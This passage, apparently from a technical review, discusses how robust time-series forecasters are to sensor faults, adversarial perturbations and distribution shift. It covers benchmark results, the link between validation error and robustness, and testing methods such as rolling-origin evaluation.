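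The correlations for the individual faults appear to use the error under the fault rather than the percentage rise, so they are not comparable with the −0.544. They are high for the first two faults mainly because those faults changed the error so little.

Using the median is also a problem because half of the test conditions involve the two mild faults, so a model's median lies near the boundary between its mild and severe results. On this measure, the rule that repeats the last value ranks fourth for robustness despite an average error under faults of 129.5, while N-BEATS, a neural network, ranks seventh with an average of 21.6. N-BEATS also had the lowest clean error of all 21 models and the fourth-lowest error under faults, so a developer who chose by clean error alone would have done fairly well.

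The finding on foundation models holds up better. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest average errors under faults, between 153 and 166, however the comparison is made. But the paper's description of them as the most accurate on clean data is exaggerated. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, while Chronos and Moirai ranked 11th and 13th.

### How much of the damage is the models' fault

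A rule that repeats the last value fits nothing to the data, so it cannot overfit. Yet its average squared error rose from 1.2 on clean data to 12.2 at the mildest severity and 283.6 at the harshest. Part of the increase in error on faulty data is therefore due to the size of the faults, which would affect any method that relies on recent readings.

The LSTM and the GRU received the same faulty readings, but their average errors rose only from 0.73 and 0.68, respectively, to 0.78, so size does not explain everything. The researchers think these networks dilute a fault by smoothing their inputs over time. The bounded internal signals in both designs probably also limit how far an extreme reading can move the forecast.

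The benchmark also favours models that react little to recent readings, because the faults never alter the outcome. In the regime-change fault, the past readings switch to a new trend and seasonal pattern but the outcome continues the old ones, so a forecaster that follows the change will be wrong.

A simple demand forecaster might predict w times the latest reading plus (1 − w) times the long-run average. If the latest reading is falsely high by s, the expected squared error rises by w²s². If demand really has risen by s and stays there, the forecast falls short by (1 − w)s, and the expected squared error rises by (1 − w)²s².

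| | False reading, 10 gigawatts too high | Real rise of 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | +81 | +1 |
| w = 0.1 | +1 | +81 |

*TS-Fault* measures only the first kind of error. A forecaster that ignored its inputs would get a perfect robustness ratio of 1, slightly better than the LSTM's 1.07. The LSTM and the GRU may have done well partly because they are insensitive to their inputs, and the benchmark cannot show whether they would have followed a real change. A developer has to decide whether sensor faults or real changes are more likely in use, and may not be able to tell from the readings alone which has happened.

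A second benchmark avoids some of these problems by reporting clean error, relative rise in error and error under faults separately. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated eight faults, including drift, spikes, stuck sensors and gaps, in data on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. They state the size of each fault; drift, for example, never exceeds 0.75 standard deviations. They too found, without relying on a ratio, that models can rank differently by clean error than by error under the most damaging fault.

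Chronos-2, the foundation model in the comparison, had the largest relative rise in error on the transformer and traffic data. On the other two datasets, it was no more accurate with clean inputs than repeating the last value. Training on inputs with random or deliberately harmful changes reduced the damage most where wrong values caused it. Training on simulated faults helped most on the traffic data, where frozen or missing readings caused the damage. This benchmark also keeps the outcomes clean, so it has the same bias towards insensitive models.

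### Perturbations chosen by an adversary

An adversary looks for the input change that does the most damage. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests six foundation models against such attacks on eight datasets.

A threat model sets out assumptions about what an attacker wants, how much the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Some attackers want any large error, while others want a particular false forecast, such as a reversed trend. The limits on what an attacker can change cover both the share of readings and the size of each change. An attacker may know everything about the model or may only be able to submit inputs and see the forecasts.

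The study's main measure is the relative rise in error:

(error after the attack − error before) / error before

It has the same bias against accurate models as the fault benchmark's ratio. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the absolute errors.

Attacks that used full knowledge of the model raised TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its original level, depending on the dataset. They raised the error of the other three models open to this kind of attack by only 4% to 163%. When the attacker could see only the forecasts, TimesFM's error rose by 96% to 399%, while that of the most resistant model, UniTS, rose by at most 23%.

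These averages also include attacks that made large changes. The attacker could alter between 25% and 100% of the readings, and the limit on each change ranged from 25% to 100% of the input's variance. For a series scaled to a variance of 1, the upper limit is one standard deviation.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the damage it does is only a lower bound on the worst case. On all eight datasets, an attack with full knowledge of the TimeMoE model did less damage than an attack without that knowledge. An attacker who knows more can always do at least as well, so the full-knowledge attack must have missed input changes that would have done more damage. The researchers suspect that the model's design obstructs the calculations that this attack relies on.

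Some choices that improve ordinary accuracy made the attacks more damaging. Extending the history from 128 to 512 readings reduced the error on clean inputs, but increased the error more than sevenfold under one setting of the attack with full knowledge. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to that attack, although the smaller version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the larger one. Size had no consistent effect when the attacker saw only the forecasts.

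Many published attacks could not be carried out on a live data feed. If a forecaster uses the last 96 hourly readings, each reading enters 96 successive forecasts. An attack designed separately for each forecast may give the same reading a different false value each time, but the system records only one value per reading. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires every false reading to stay the same across forecasts and limits each change to 10% of the reading.

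Under those limits, their most effective attack raised the average squared error of four neural networks by 11% on transformer data, 26% on electricity consumption and 10% on road traffic. When they designed the attack on one network and used it against the others, the error rose by only 2% to 8%. The models and limits differ from those in the foundation-model study, so the consistency requirement may explain only part of the gap.

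In their small comparison, choosing the network with the lowest clean error would also have given the lowest error under attack on two of the three datasets. On the transformer and traffic data, the four networks ranked in the same order before and after the attack. On electricity consumption, the network that was most accurate on clean data fell to third place when its error rose by 56%.

### Altered observations in weather forecasting

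Weather forecasts depend on observations from many countries and organisations, which gives an attacker many places to interfere. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, one of the AI models that later beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records. Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements was enough to produce false forecasts of heavy rain, hurricanes and heatwaves. The attack could also hide real events, and in one test it moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. The changes stayed within the normal variation of the data, and even under theoretically ideal conditions the detection rate was below 3.1%.

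*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that small changes to an AI weather model's starting conditions can steer it towards chosen false forecasts. So a model can be very accurate on average, and even on record-breaking days, and still be easy to steer.

The threat is narrower than these results may suggest, because Imgrund and colleagues changed the gridded starting conditions directly. A real attacker would have to alter satellite readings, which weather services blend with other observations and a recent forecast before any model uses them. Imgrund and colleagues argue that one compromised satellite could have enough influence, since a polar-orbiting satellite covers the whole Earth about every 12 hours. They also assume that the attacker knows the model completely, which is plausible because developers have published many leading weather models.

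The atmosphere is also sensitive to small differences in its starting state, so even a perfect weather model would sometimes correctly give a very different forecast after a tiny change to its input. To show that the AI model's sensitivity is a defect, researchers would need to know how the real atmosphere, or a good physics-based model, responds to the same change.

### A harder world or a worse forecast

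With simulated data, researchers can separate a forecaster's mistakes from the difficulty of its task, because they know the process that generates the outcomes. They use the split of expected squared error from the first section, with ŷ as the forecast and μ as the conditional mean of the outcome Y:

E[(Y − ŷ)²] = Var(Y) + (ŷ − μ)²

A forecast's error is (Y − μ) + (μ − ŷ), where Y is the outcome, ŷ is the forecast, and μ is the best possible forecast, the mean of Y given what is known at forecast time. Because μ − ŷ is fixed at that time and Y − μ averages zero, the expected squared error is the unavoidable variance of Y around μ plus the squared distance between ŷ and μ. When conditions change, the expected squared error rises by the sum of the increases in these two terms. Suppose a storm raises the variance of demand from 1 to 4 squared gigawatts and a forecaster's squared distance from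 the best forecast from 0.1 to 0.4. Its expected squared error quadruples from 1.1 to 4.4, but only 0.3 of the added 3.3, or about 9%, comes from a worse forecast.

Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, applied this split to simulated series, changing one feature of the process at a time. They first checked the method on cases with known answers. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise should add only unavoidable error, and the method classified 99.8% of the added error as unavoidable. Hiding the latest reading from a forecaster should only worsen its forecast, and the method attributed all of the added error to the worse forecast.

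Their main experiment used four linked series. Each value was the sum of 0.45 times the series' own previous value, 0.18 times a neighbour's previous value, and random noise. The researchers trained or loaded six forecasters, then raised the neighbour's weight to 0.26, 0.34 or 0.42. Stronger links pass each random shock around the group for longer, so even the best possible forecast becomes less accurate. Only 0.7% to 3.9% of the added error came from forecasts moving further from the best possible one. In a separate system of eight series, the share was 0.8% to 3.0%, and with other patterns of links it reached 9%.

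These small shares are averages over 192 steps, so they depend heavily on how far ahead the forecasts run. The effect of the horizon follows from the published weights. Suppose a forecaster has learned the old relation perfectly, and the link weight rises from 0.18 to 0.34 just as it makes its forecast. One step ahead, the unavoidable variance does not change, so all of the added error comes from using the wrong relation. Two steps ahead, about a third of it does. Much further ahead, the best forecast is close to the long-run average, which has not changed, so hardly any of the added error comes from the forecaster's mistake. An operator who needs only the next hour's value could therefore face a mostly avoidable error in the same system.

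In other tests, forecasting clearly failed. When Lin and colleagues added a strong trend to a single series without changing the noise, the squared distance for the neural network TSMixer rose by 0.305, several times the noise variance of 0.04. They had retrained the network on the series with the trend, so the error rose because it failed to learn the trend, not because the trend was new to it. PatchTST, trained in the same way, was hardly affected.

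Raw error can rise even as forecasts get closer to the best possible one. Making a series switch more often between two levels had this effect on 14 of 24 forecasters. Faster switching makes the future harder to predict, but it also brings the best forecast closer to the long-run average, which is easy to approximate.

Several striking patterns from the first round, which used ten simulated series per condition, did not hold up on new data. The researchers fixed five comparisons in advance and repeated them on three new batches of simulated data. Only one had clear support in every batch: with faster switching, a group of four forecasters moved closer to the best possible forecast at long range. One reversed in all three batches, two did not replicate, and one kept its direction but was clear only when the batches were pooled. Many published robustness comparisons rely on a single split of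 a few real datasets, so some of their rankings may be equally unstable.

### When to call a forecaster fragile

A large rise in error makes a forecaster fragile by the definition used so far, but the split shows that even the best possible forecaster's error can rise this much. The remedy depends on why the error rose. If the future has become less predictable, retraining will not help much, and an operator needs wider prediction intervals and more reserve capacity. A forecaster whose 90% intervals stay narrow under those conditions has failed, even if its central forecast is perfect. If the forecast has moved away from the best possible one, better data, a different model or faster adaptation may help.

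Part of a model's distance from the best forecast can come from missing information rather than a flaw in the model, since no forecaster can recover a reading that never arrived if nothing else reveals it. In the fault benchmarks, the outcomes stay the same, so all of the added error is distance from what a forecaster with clean readings could have achieved. Some of that distance may be unavoidable for a forecaster that has only the faulty readings.

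The best possible forecast, the true conditional mean, is unknown for real data, but comparing two forecasters on the same cases can show the minimum distance between the worse one and that forecast. Both errors include the same unavoidable uncertainty, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If forecaster A's expected squared error exceeds B's by 5, A's squared distance from the best possible forecast must average at least 5. In *TS-Fault*, TimesFM had an average squared error of 162.7 on the faulty readings, compared with 0.78 for the GRU. Nearly all of TimesFM's error was therefore avoidable with the same inputs, at least for a forecaster that did not follow the false change.

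## Does a lower validation error go with greater robustness?

Across the 21 forecasters in *TS-Fault*, error on clean data barely predicted error under faults. For image classifiers, by contrast, accuracy on ordinary test images can predict accuracy on unfamiliar images almost perfectly. If the same were true of forecasters, choosing the one with the lowest validation error would be a good way to get a robust one.

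### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one both on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source or period. The models ranged from logistic regression to large neural networks and differed in size, settings, training time and amount of training data.

The team plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line on this scale.

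| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The usual test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
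| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The models usually lost accuracy on the shifted data, but their accuracy on unshifted data predicted how much. Stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data changed a model's accuracy on both the original CIFAR-10 test set and a rebuilt one, but the two accuracies kept the same linear relationship. The satellite image test is the closest to forecasting because its shifted images are from later years.

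Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such lines can arise. The inputs of two classes are normally distributed in d dimensions around opposite centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

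where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

This result holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. That assumption may be reasonable for a new batch of photographs, but it is doubtful for an electricity market in which yesterday's price no longer predicts today's well. That change most harms the forecasters that gained the most accuracy from using yesterday's price.

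Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a different hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. When independent random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the noisy images had an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images. A likely reason is that independent noise swamps the directions in which images vary little, so it does most harm to models that rely on those directions. Accuracy under deliberate attacks also has no linear relationship with ordinary accuracy.

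### Effective robustness

When a line relates models' ordinary accuracy to their accuracy on shifted data, a model can do well on shifted data simply because it is accurate in general. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting effective robustness, a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues. It is the model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy on that data that the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy.

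Suppose the line multiplies probit accuracy by 0.7. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy should score 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 95% should score 87.5%. If the first model scores 85% and the second scores the predicted 87.5%, the first has an effective robustness of 3.5 percentage points. The second has none, but it is still more accurate on the shifted data.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses moves it above the line, even though both of its accuracies fall.

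*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that, among models that combine several kinds of data, the more accurate ones tended to remain more accurate when the inputs were imperfect. But they also tended to lose accuracy faster when the comparison accounted for their starting accuracy, so their effective robustness was lower.

Pretraining on other data sometimes produced effective robustness. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training were more accurate on rebuilt test sets than is usual for models with the same accuracy on the original test set. After training on CIFAR-10, such models were more accurate on both the original and rebuilt sets but no longer had this advantage.

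### Why a strong correlation may not help a buyer

A correlation calculated across thousands of models includes many that nobody would consider using, but a grid operator buying a demand forecaster compares only a few of the best, whose validation errors are nearly equal.

Suppose 201 forecasters have validation errors ranging from 1.00 to 5.00 gigawatts in steps of 0.02. After a shift, each forecaster's error is 1.5 times its validation error plus a deviation of its own, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2 gigawatts. Validation error then accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in shifted error across all 201.

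The five best forecasters have validation errors of 1.00 to 1.08, so their predicted errors after the shift range from 1.50 to 1.62. Their individual deviations from these predictions are larger than the differences between the predictions. Among the five, validation error accounts for about 4% of the variation in shifted error. If the deviations are normally distributed, the forecaster with the lowest validation error has about a 54% chance of beating the runner-up after the shift and about a 66% chance of beating the fifth.

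Validation error is still useful here because it rules out forecasters whose shifted error would be 5 or 7 gigawatts. But it helps little in ranking the forecasters that remain, as Xue also found on synthetic data.

The fourth premise, that choosing the lowest validation error does not favour robust forecasters, is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is often false for a wide range of candidates, but can be nearly true for a shortlist.

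### Datasets where more accurate models do worse

A reversed ranking, in which models with lower validation error are less robust, is a bigger problem than a weak one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found reversals on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, more retraining slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

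The models varied little in ordinary accuracy, so the team also trained models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. The downward trend then became obvious, although less accurate models showed an upward trend. In further experiments with standard training methods, the team found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes of training, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy. Researchers who keep only the models with the best validation accuracy can miss the trade-off too, because they discard the models that could show it.

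This happens because an input that improves estimates in one setting makes them worse in another. Suppose a health agency estimates this week's flu level from last week's level and search volume. Last week's level differs from this week's by an error with variance 1. Search volume equals this week's level plus unrelated searches, which have variance v. If the two errors are independent and average zero, an estimate that puts weight w on search volume and 1 − w on last week's level has an expected squared error of (1 − w)² + vw².

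| Weight on searches | Error in validation (v = 1) | Error during heavy news coverage (v = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 0.1, both errors fall, so models in this range would show the same positive relation that Miller and colleagues found. From 0.1 to 0.5, validation error keeps falling while the error in a week of heavy news coverage nearly triples. A developer who minimises validation error chooses 0.5, the worst weight in the table for such a week.

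Noisy training labels can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rose together. When the team corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, networks that were more accurate on ordinary images were less accurate on shifted ones. Among networks that did not fit every label, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

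Their explanation is close to Hao and Zhang's. The memorised noise spreads over many irrelevant inputs, and the effects of a shift in those inputs can add up to a large error. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets improved accuracy on ordinary data but reduced it on shifted data.

A label noise rate of one half is extreme, and the reversal also depended on the misleading clue. But almost every outcome forecasters deal with is noisy, so the result gives developers another reason to be wary of a forecaster whose training error is far below its validation error.

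### Reversals inside a pooled test set

A model that is more accurate on ordinary data can also be more accurate on a shifted test set overall, yet less accurate on most of that set. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on ordinary data. On three-quarters of the shifted cases, A scores 80% and B scores 78%, while on the other quarter A scores 50% and B scores 80%. Overall, B leads by 78.5% to 72.5%.

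In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for cases where models that are more accurate on data like their training data are less accurate on data from elsewhere. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across the models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. When they measured outside accuracy on only a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the outside set, the correlation was −0.60.

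The team searched for the subset with the most negative correlation in one group of models, then measured the correlation in another group, so the search did not guarantee a reversal. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the X-rays that models most often misclassified, so difficult cases alone do not explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when no family of network designs appeared in both groups.

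A reversed subset could include about half of a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of a dataset of drawings and photographs. Vision-language models, which the team tested without training them on these datasets, had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the selected subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not regard this as proof of robustness, because the ordinary and selected images may have been equally new to those models, or equally familiar.

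These subsets are also hard to describe. One category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays, and a hospital could not have used this modest difference to identify in advance which patients were at risk. A hospital whose patients resemble the full set would still make fewer errors overall with the more accurate model. The finding matters most to users whose cases fall mainly in one of these subsets, or who need to know which patients the errors will affect.

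Another objection is that most benchmarks could not have shown a reversal. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which shifted data can reveal that a model relies on a misleading clue. When those conditions hold, ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive relation. Most leading benchmarks show a strong positive relation, so they are poor tests of whether a model relies on misleading clues.

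Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If tubes are just as common in the shifted data, relying on them improves accuracy on both datasets, so the benchmark cannot expose the mistake.

This argument limits what we can conclude from the straight lines, but it does not show that harmful shifts are common, because keeping only the benchmarks without a line guarantees that no line will be found. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends datasets from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The 2009 flu pandemic was such a test for Google Flu Trends.

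### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) claim in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some tasks, no model can be both highly accurate and robust to small deliberate changes to its input. They prove this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1.

One sturdy input equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, say 10,000, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak input matches the label only slightly more often than chance, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time. An opponent may change every input by up to 0.06.

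1. The sturdy input alone gives 95% accuracy, so a more accurate classifier must use the weak inputs.
2. When the two kinds of input disagree in ordinary data, the sturdy one is almost always wrong, so an accurate classifier must follow the weak ones.
3. By moving every weak input by 0.06, the opponent changes its mean from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the other class.
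4. In the 95% of cases where the sturdy input is right, the altered case looks like an ordinary disagreement, and the classifier follows the weak inputs to the wrong answer.

Therefore a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. With 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy input has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy. Even unlimited data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the task itself.

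Real classifiers showed a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes to an image tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, the change needed shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper suggests that a model has to be more sensitive to small details to tell similar dog breeds apart.

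Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the third step fails on standard image datasets. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, attacks on CIFAR-10 typically change each value by at most 0.031, but even the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one value. The other three datasets they measured were also well separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

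If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is right on every input, even after a change of less than r, because the changed input is still closer to its own class. In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak inputs of the two classes overlap, so there is no such gap.

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between sampled images, but the nearest-class rule requires knowing all possible images of each class. Their result shows that a good classifier could exist, but not that anyone can train it. They blame existing training methods, which left large gaps between training and test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

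The reply applies less well to forecasting. Electricity demand varies continuously, so there is no gap between classes, and two nearly identical days can have different demand. In the earlier wind-power example, accuracy and robustness conflict. When the barometers are accurate, the best forecast is 500 megawatts for each hectopascal of pressure difference. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 3 hectopascals, and faulty barometers add an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 hectopascals. The weight of 500 then adds a typical error of 1,000 megawatts. A weight of 346 reduces this to about 830 megawatts, but adds an error of about 460 megawatts when the barometers work. No single weight is best in both conditions, though a forecaster that could detect the fault could switch weights.

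*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives simple examples in which the effect of higher accuracy on robustness depends on how often a disturbance changes the model's predictions. With two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right. If a disturbance changes 10% of answers, regardless of whether they were right, raising ordinary accuracy from 80% to 95% raises accuracy under the disturbance from 74% to 86%. If it changes 60% of answers, the same improvement lowers accuracy under the disturbance from 44% to 41%. In this setting, higher ordinary accuracy hurts only when the disturbance changes more than half of the answers.

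*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict to shortcuts and recommends relying on the causes of the outcome, which should stay predictive when other things change. This rule can be too strict. In the flu example, searches are an effect of illness, so the rule would exclude them and leave the error at 1. A small weight on searches gives a lower error both in ordinary weeks and during heavy news coverage.

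### Forecast error and driving performance

A forecast can also change the conditions it predicts. A self-driving car forecasts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go and uses those forecasts to plan its path. If it expects another car to yield, it may pull out, and the other driver reacts to that. Recorded data cannot show this reaction, because the people in the recording were responding to what the original car did.

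In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained trajectory forecasters on data from a traffic simulator and measured the average distance between forecast and actual positions on recorded scenes. They then let eight of the forecasters guide a car in the same simulator, with two planning programs, and combined safety, speed and smoothness into a driving score.

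Error on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, forecasters with larger errors tended to have better driving scores, though Tran and colleagues do not believe this is a real effect. Error measured while the forecaster was guiding the car predicted the driving score much better. The switch from recorded to live error accounted for 77% of the mismatch between forecast error and driving performance with the simple planner and 70% with the sophisticated one.

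Those percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only eight forecasters. They imply that the correlation between error and driving score moved from about 0 to −0.77 with the simple planner, and from about 0.65 to −0.51 with the other, where −1 would mean that lower error went perfectly with a higher score. The 95% interval for the −0.51 runs from about −0.9 to 0.3.

Speed mattered too. The table shows results for six of the forecasters with the sophisticated planner, first in real time and then with 30 times as much computing time.

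| Forecaster | Seconds per forecast | Driving score, real time | Driving score, extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, assuming that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity worked best. The extra time removed most of the neural networks' disadvantage, so slow computation, rather than bad forecasts, caused much of that disadvantage. The study used simulated traffic and perfect information about the surroundings, and real drivers may react differently.

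This problem does not affect every forecaster. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, so recorded data can test it fairly. The problem is more serious when the forecaster's users can change the quantity it predicts, as a trader large enough to move prices can.

### When validation error is a fair guide

Teney and colleagues suggest that the relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data depends on the size of the shift. Small shifts preserve it, larger ones weaken or reverse it, and after extreme ones no model does well. But size alone does not predict the outcome. Miller and colleagues added two kinds of noise of similar magnitude to CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on the original and noisy images was closely related for only one of them. It matters more whether the shift damages the patterns that gave the more accurate models their advantage.

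Validation error is a fair guide to robustness when new data come from nearly the same process, or when conditions become harder in a way that affects all the candidates alike, as with the artificial fog. It can also work across years and places if the relationships useful for prediction still hold, as they did in the satellite images. Even then, it is much better at separating good forecasters from poor ones than at ranking the best few.

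A lower validation error is a poor guide to robustness when a relation that the best forecasters exploit breaks down, such as the link between searches and flu. It is also a poor guide when someone deliberately attacks the forecaster, when forecasts change people's behaviour, or when a sensor fault is large relative to the normal variation in a quantity the forecaster relies on. Many of the most damaging shifts for a forecaster are of these kinds.

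A developer often cannot tell in advance which kind of shift will come. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data before the true answers are known. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that most of them do well on artificially corrupted images but generally fail on natural shifts. Past shifts offer better evidence. Miller and colleagues argue that a developer who has seen a straight line for one shift can reasonably expect it for similar ones. For a demand forecaster, this means checking whether the models that were best in ordinary winters were also best in the last severe one.

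## Tests that can expose fragility before deployment

A developer can test for most of these weaknesses before deploying a forecaster. No single test finds them all, and each requires data, computing time or months of waiting. The least demanding tests use only past data.

### Rolling the forecast date forward

In rolling-origin evaluation, a developer picks a past date, fits the forecaster on earlier data, scores its forecasts for the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes one version in which the training data grow with each step and another in which a fixed-length window drops the oldest data as it moves forward. The second version helps when the oldest data come from a different regime.

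The training data also have to stop early enough that every outcome in them is known on the forecast date. A model that forecasts demand 36 hours ahead learns from rows that each pair the inputs at one hour with demand 36 hours later. On the forecast date, the outcomes for the last 35 rows have not happened yet, so a developer who includes them is training the model on data that would not have been available. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, gives the general rule that a developer forecasting h periods ahead should remove the last h − 1 rows. If meter readings take three days to arrive, the developer should remove more.

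Refitting and testing a forecaster year by year shows when it fails. Stanford MSE 125 did this with its seasonal model of US retail sales for each year from 2005 to 2025. The error was low in calm years, jumped in the 2008–09 financial crisis and rose much further in the pandemic. Testing only on 2013 to 2019, as in the comparison of splits, would have missed both jumps.

The method requires one fit per date, so monthly refits over five years mean 60 fits for every candidate. The number and spacing of the dates also matter. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends test periods covering at least a month for short-range forecasts of data recorded several times a day. That may be enough to average out daily noise, but a month in spring does not include winter cold. However many dates a developer uses, the method only tests forecasters on conditions that have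 already occurred.

### Withholding severe events and whole places

A developer can test how a forecaster performs in conditions it was not trained on by removing every example of one condition from the training data and testing on the removed cases. The withheld-storm experiment did this for tropical cyclones. The same procedure works for a period of unusual prices or the coldest weeks on record.

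The split between training and test data is easy to get wrong. Course notes for Stanford's MSE 125 describe a linear model of air quality in Mono County, California, trained on days when the pollution index was below 300 and tested on the remaining days. On a day when the index reached 7,835, the model predicted 30. According to the notes, day-to-day changes below 300 are mostly noise, so the model learned to ignore the previous day's value.

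The split probably contributed. It sorted days by their outcome, so the training data kept the ordinary days that came right after extreme ones but lost every extreme day that followed another. The model could therefore learn that an index in the thousands always falls back to normal overnight. Some dust storms may also have arrived with no sign in the previous day's air, and no model with these inputs could have predicted those. A better split would remove whole episodes, along with some days on either side, and define them by something known at forecast time, such as the temperature forecast.

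Developers normally retrain on all the data before deployment, so this test evaluates the method of building the model rather than the final model. The final model should do better on conditions like the removed ones, though worse conditions may still occur after deployment. The small number of events is a bigger limitation. Four cold spells provide only about four independent cases, even if they last 400 hours.

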